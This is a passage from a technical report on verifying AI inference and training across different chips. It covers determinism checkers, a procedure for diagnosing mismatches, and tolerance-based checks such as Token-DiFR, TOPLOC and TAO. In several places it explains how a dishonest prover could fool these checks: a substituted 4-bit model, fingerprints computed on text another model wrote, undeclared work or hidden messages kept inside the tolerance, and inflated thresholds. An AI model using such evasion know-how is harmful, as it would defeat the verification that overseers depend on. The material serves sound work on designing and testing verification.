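One checker compares the text of any instruction it can't interpret, which can make it miss a match. It correctly put all 6,304 versions of one FP16 matrix-multiplication kernel in a single group. But it sorted the versions of a softmax kernel into eight groups when their outputs formed only four, and those of FlashAttention into 2,655 groups instead of 266.

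The Nvidia checker also works with Triton's tool for finding the fastest version of a kernel, limiting the search to versions with the same signature. Two states that had agreed on an order of additions could each use a tool like this to tune their kernels without changing the output bits.

Yang and colleagues ran each checker only on its own vendor's kernels, so they have not shown that an Nvidia kernel can be compared with an AMD kernel this way. Both checkers represent trees the same way, which suggests that the comparison is feasible for kernels that use only ordinary FP32 additions and multiplications. Someone would first have to translate both vendors' instructions into common terms, because the instruction text never matches between vendors.

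A comparison across vendors could be wrong for kernels that use matrix units. If both checkers modeled each matrix instruction as rounding once, as the Nvidia checker does, an A100 kernel and an MI300X kernel could get the same signature and still return different bits.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A mismatch can come from a software bug, a faulty chip, a misreported setting or a false claim. The differing bits rarely show which, so the two sides need a procedure that rules out the innocent explanations:

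1. **Check the record.** Compare hashes of the weights, the exact prompt and every declared setting.
2. **Repeat the run.** Each side runs the job several times on one machine, then on a second machine with the same chip model and software.
3. **Find the operation.** Use binary search, as for two training runs that disagree, but on the intermediate results within the model. With 36 blocks, six comparisons are enough to find the block.
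4. **Run the reference.** Give that one operation the same inputs on both sides and compare both results with a slow reference implementation.
5. **Try other settings.** Rerun the job with other plausible batch sizes, kernels and library versions, and look for one that reproduces the recorded bits.

The search in step 3 always ends at an operation whose inputs match but whose output differs. That may not be the first difference in the run, because an earlier difference could have disappeared. Schlögl and colleagues saw this in a layer of one image classifier, where the number of distinct results across platforms fell.

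| Finding | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs on one machine differ | Atomic additions or faulty memory |
| One machine always differs from others with the same chip and software | A faulty chip |
| All of one side's machines agree with each other but not with the reference | A software bug, or an error in the reference |
| Another setting reproduces the recorded bits | A misreported setting |
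| The prover's machines now match the reference but the record doesn't | A corrupted or false record |

The test for a faulty chip works because healthy chips of the same type produce identical results. Cankaya ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ten times on each of seven Nvidia products, and each product gave the same results every time. Two versions of the A100 matched each other, as did two versions of the H100 and the H200. The A100 and L40S use the same 16-bit arithmetic in their matrix units but did not match, so the difference probably came from their software's choice of kernels.

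The size of a mismatch is another clue to which settings are wrong, since some change the outputs much more than others. In Cankaya's experiments, the effects of wrong settings roughly added up, so correcting one reduced the mismatch.

These tests can't establish intent, since a prover that declared the wrong library version may have made a mistake or may be hiding something. But an honest prover that kept the old software should eventually be able to find a configuration that reproduces its record. If no configuration does, and the record isn't corrupted, the claim is probably false.

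#### A reference both sides can read

The reference implementation defines the right answer, so it should be short enough for engineers on both sides to check line by line. It should run on an ordinary processor, in one thread, with its own versions of exponentials and similar functions. For one entry of a matrix product with an agreed left-to-right order, it can be as simple as this:

```
s = 0
for k = 1 to K:
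    s = fma(a[k], b[k], s)    # rounds once, to FP32
return s
```

The reference implementation's speed hardly matters, because a dispute over one entry usually involves only a few thousand multiplications. Each side can write its own version from the same specification, and the two can compare them before any dispute arises. They should do this carefully, because an unnoticed bug in a shared reference would make wrong results count as correct.

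If the prover uses its vendor's fast kernels, the reference must also model the matrix unit. Cankaya used the emulator as such a reference, comparing it with a CUTLASS kernel on a real GPU and with the same model running in standard software. When the emulator matched CUTLASS but the standard software differed from both, the emulator's model of the chip was right and the difference came from the kernel the standard software had chosen.

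### Accepting a range of answers

The parties can agree on a tolerance instead of removing every difference. The verifier reruns the work on its own chip and accepts results within that tolerance. Researchers have built such checks to compare tokens, internal values and the results of individual operations.

#### Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR, the first of two methods by Karvonen and colleagues, uses the fact that a shared random seed leaves very little freedom in the choice of tokens. Many inference programs pick a token by adding random noise $g_i$ to each logit $\ell_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, and taking the highest total. The verifier generates the same noise from the seed and computes how far the declared token $t^*$ falls short of its own winner:

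$$\text{score} = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

If the verifier's totals are 21.90 for "so" and 21.89 for "therefore", a declared "therefore" scores 0.01, which rounding could explain. A declared word with a total of 15 scores 6.9, which is too large a gap for rounding to explain. Between honest set-ups, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and flags a batch if the average exceeds a threshold.

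Without a shared seed, a token with a probability of 30% is a legitimate choice 30% of the time, so the verifier can check only whether the text looks typical of the model. A cheating provider can defeat a simple version of this check. Karvonen and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of a model and adjusted its temperature until its text looked as probable, on average, as the original model's. The simple check then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

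#### Fingerprints of internal values

Their second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal values. Each side multiplies its list of several thousand values by the same random matrix to get a short list of, say, eight. The method then measures the distance between the two short lists, which approximates the distance between the full lists.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needs for nearly perfect detection while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest batches:

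| Undeclared change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | about 300 | 2–4 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | cannot detect |
| KV cache stored in FP8 | 1,000–5,000 | about 4 on Llama 3.1 8B, 16–20 on Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | up to a few thousand on models with 8 billion parameters | cannot detect |

Internal values can't reveal a wrong seed or temperature because they show only that the declared model processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider could produce the text by any means, run it through the declared model afterwards and submit fingerprints that match perfectly.

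*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar fingerprint. Every 32 tokens, the prover makes a 258-byte record of the 128 largest values in the last layer's output. Large values are less sensitive to rounding. In one test, 99.5% of the top 128 had the same exponent in both runs, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values. The verifier rejects the record if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the fraction bits differ too much.

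| Comparison | Exponents that differed, of 128 |
|---|---|
| Honest runs on different GPUs | at most 20 |
| Honest runs with different attention implementations | at most 28 |
| Limit | 38 |
| Hidden instructions added to the prompt | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms or missed changes. They chose the limits after studying the errors in the same experiments, so the error rates on new models or chips could be higher. They also say that the margin between FP8 and BF16 is small, that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect, and that a small model could write the text while the large one supplies the fingerprints.

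*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC while training a reasoning model on computers contributed by strangers. The project adds separate checks on how those computers sampled tokens. Checking an output can be up to 100 times faster than generating it.

#### Limits for each operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a tolerance for every operation in the model. The prover publishes hashes of its work. As in Verde, a dispute narrows to one operation, but in *TAO* the challenger looks for the first part of the model whose output is outside the tolerance. If the prover divides the disputed part into four each round, a dispute over a model with 1,000 operations takes five rounds.

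A referee can then apply a worst-case limit from rounding theory. For a sum of $n$ FP32 products, the standard limit is roughly

$$|\text{error}| \le n \cdot 2^{-24} \sum_k |a_k b_k|$$

For 4,096 products, this allows an error of 0.024% of the sum of magnitudes. Actual errors are usually much smaller because individual rounding errors partly cancel. Yao and colleagues measured errors on four GPU models and found that limits based on those measurements could be 100 to 1,000 times tighter for transformers.

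They then attacked their own scheme by slightly changing intermediate results to alter the model's output. Up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the theoretical limits, but none succeeded against the measured ones, which also caused no false alarms. The scheme added 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's running time.

The tighter limits require a committee with an honest majority to vote on the disputed operation. Two rival states would have to agree on a committee they both trust, perhaps with members from third countries. The theoretical limits assume FP32 arithmetic that rounds to the nearest representable number, so BF16 matrix units that truncate would need new formulas.

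### When a tolerance is good enough

The main argument for a tolerance is that the prover can keep its fastest kernels. It doesn't need to share their source code, and the verifier doesn't need to model the prover's chip. Exact methods can be slow, and they slowed Open-1B's training five- to sevenfold.

Most of the evidence comes from Nvidia chips. Ong and colleagues compared A100s with RTX 4090s, and Yao and colleagues used four GPU models. Karvonen and colleagues used A100s and H200s in their main experiments. They also spot-checked companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, but a commercial service's results also depend on its software and settings, so this wasn't a controlled comparison of chips.

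Supporting a second vendor's chips would probably require a wider tolerance, which makes small changes harder to detect. This happened even with two Nvidia chips, the A100 and H200. When Karvonen and colleagues set one threshold for both chips running Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 from averaged Token-DiFR scores. Honest runs in Hugging Face Transformers differed from the reference about as much as runs with an FP8 cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left the Transformers runs out of the main threshold.

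Setting the threshold also requires honest runs. If the only Ascend runs come from the state under inspection, that state could use noisy settings to widen the tolerance before any checks begin. To prevent this, the verifier would need its own chips or supervised access to the prover's.

A dishonest prover can then hide any change that stays within the tolerance. For example, it could run undeclared requests, since Cankaya's approximate reruns couldn't detect a different batch size. The attacks by Yao and colleagues don't address this because they were designed to change the model's answer, which a prover hiding extra work doesn't need to do. The prover could also use the tolerance to hide messages.

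Checks can also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest batches, 3,200 checks produce about 32 false alarms. A verifier can reduce that number by raising the threshold, which makes cheating easier, or by pooling more tokens, which makes brief cheating harder to detect.

A verifier could combine the two approaches by screening a large sample with a tolerance, then checking a smaller random sample exactly. The smaller sample should include batches that passed the screening, since a careful cheater would pass the screening.

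| Situation | Method | What to compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have and trust the same chip model | Record all settings and rerun | Hash of a late hidden state, plus tokens | Backdoors in the shared chip |
| Different chips, and the prover accepts slower FP32 kernels | Agreed order of additions | Hash of logits | Loses the speed of the matrix units |
| Different chips, and the prover accepts integer or four-bit arithmetic | Exact sums, with agreed floating-point steps | Hash of logits or training state | May reduce the model's accuracy |
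| The prover keeps its fast kernels on a chip with a published model | Emulate a random sample on CPUs | Hash of a late hidden state | Slow, and needs updating with the software |
| The prover keeps its fast floating-point kernels on a chip nobody has modelled | Tolerance, until someone measures the chip | Token scores and internal values | Small changes can go undetected |
| Audit of a training run | Fixed order or exact sums throughout, with a hash at each step | Weights, gradients and optimizer state | A random sample can miss one altered step |
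| Only large violations matter | Tolerance | Token scores or internal values | Needs trusted runs to set the threshold |
| A customer checks a hosted open model | Token-DiFR | Tokens, with a known seed or with no randomness | Brief or small changes are hard to detect |
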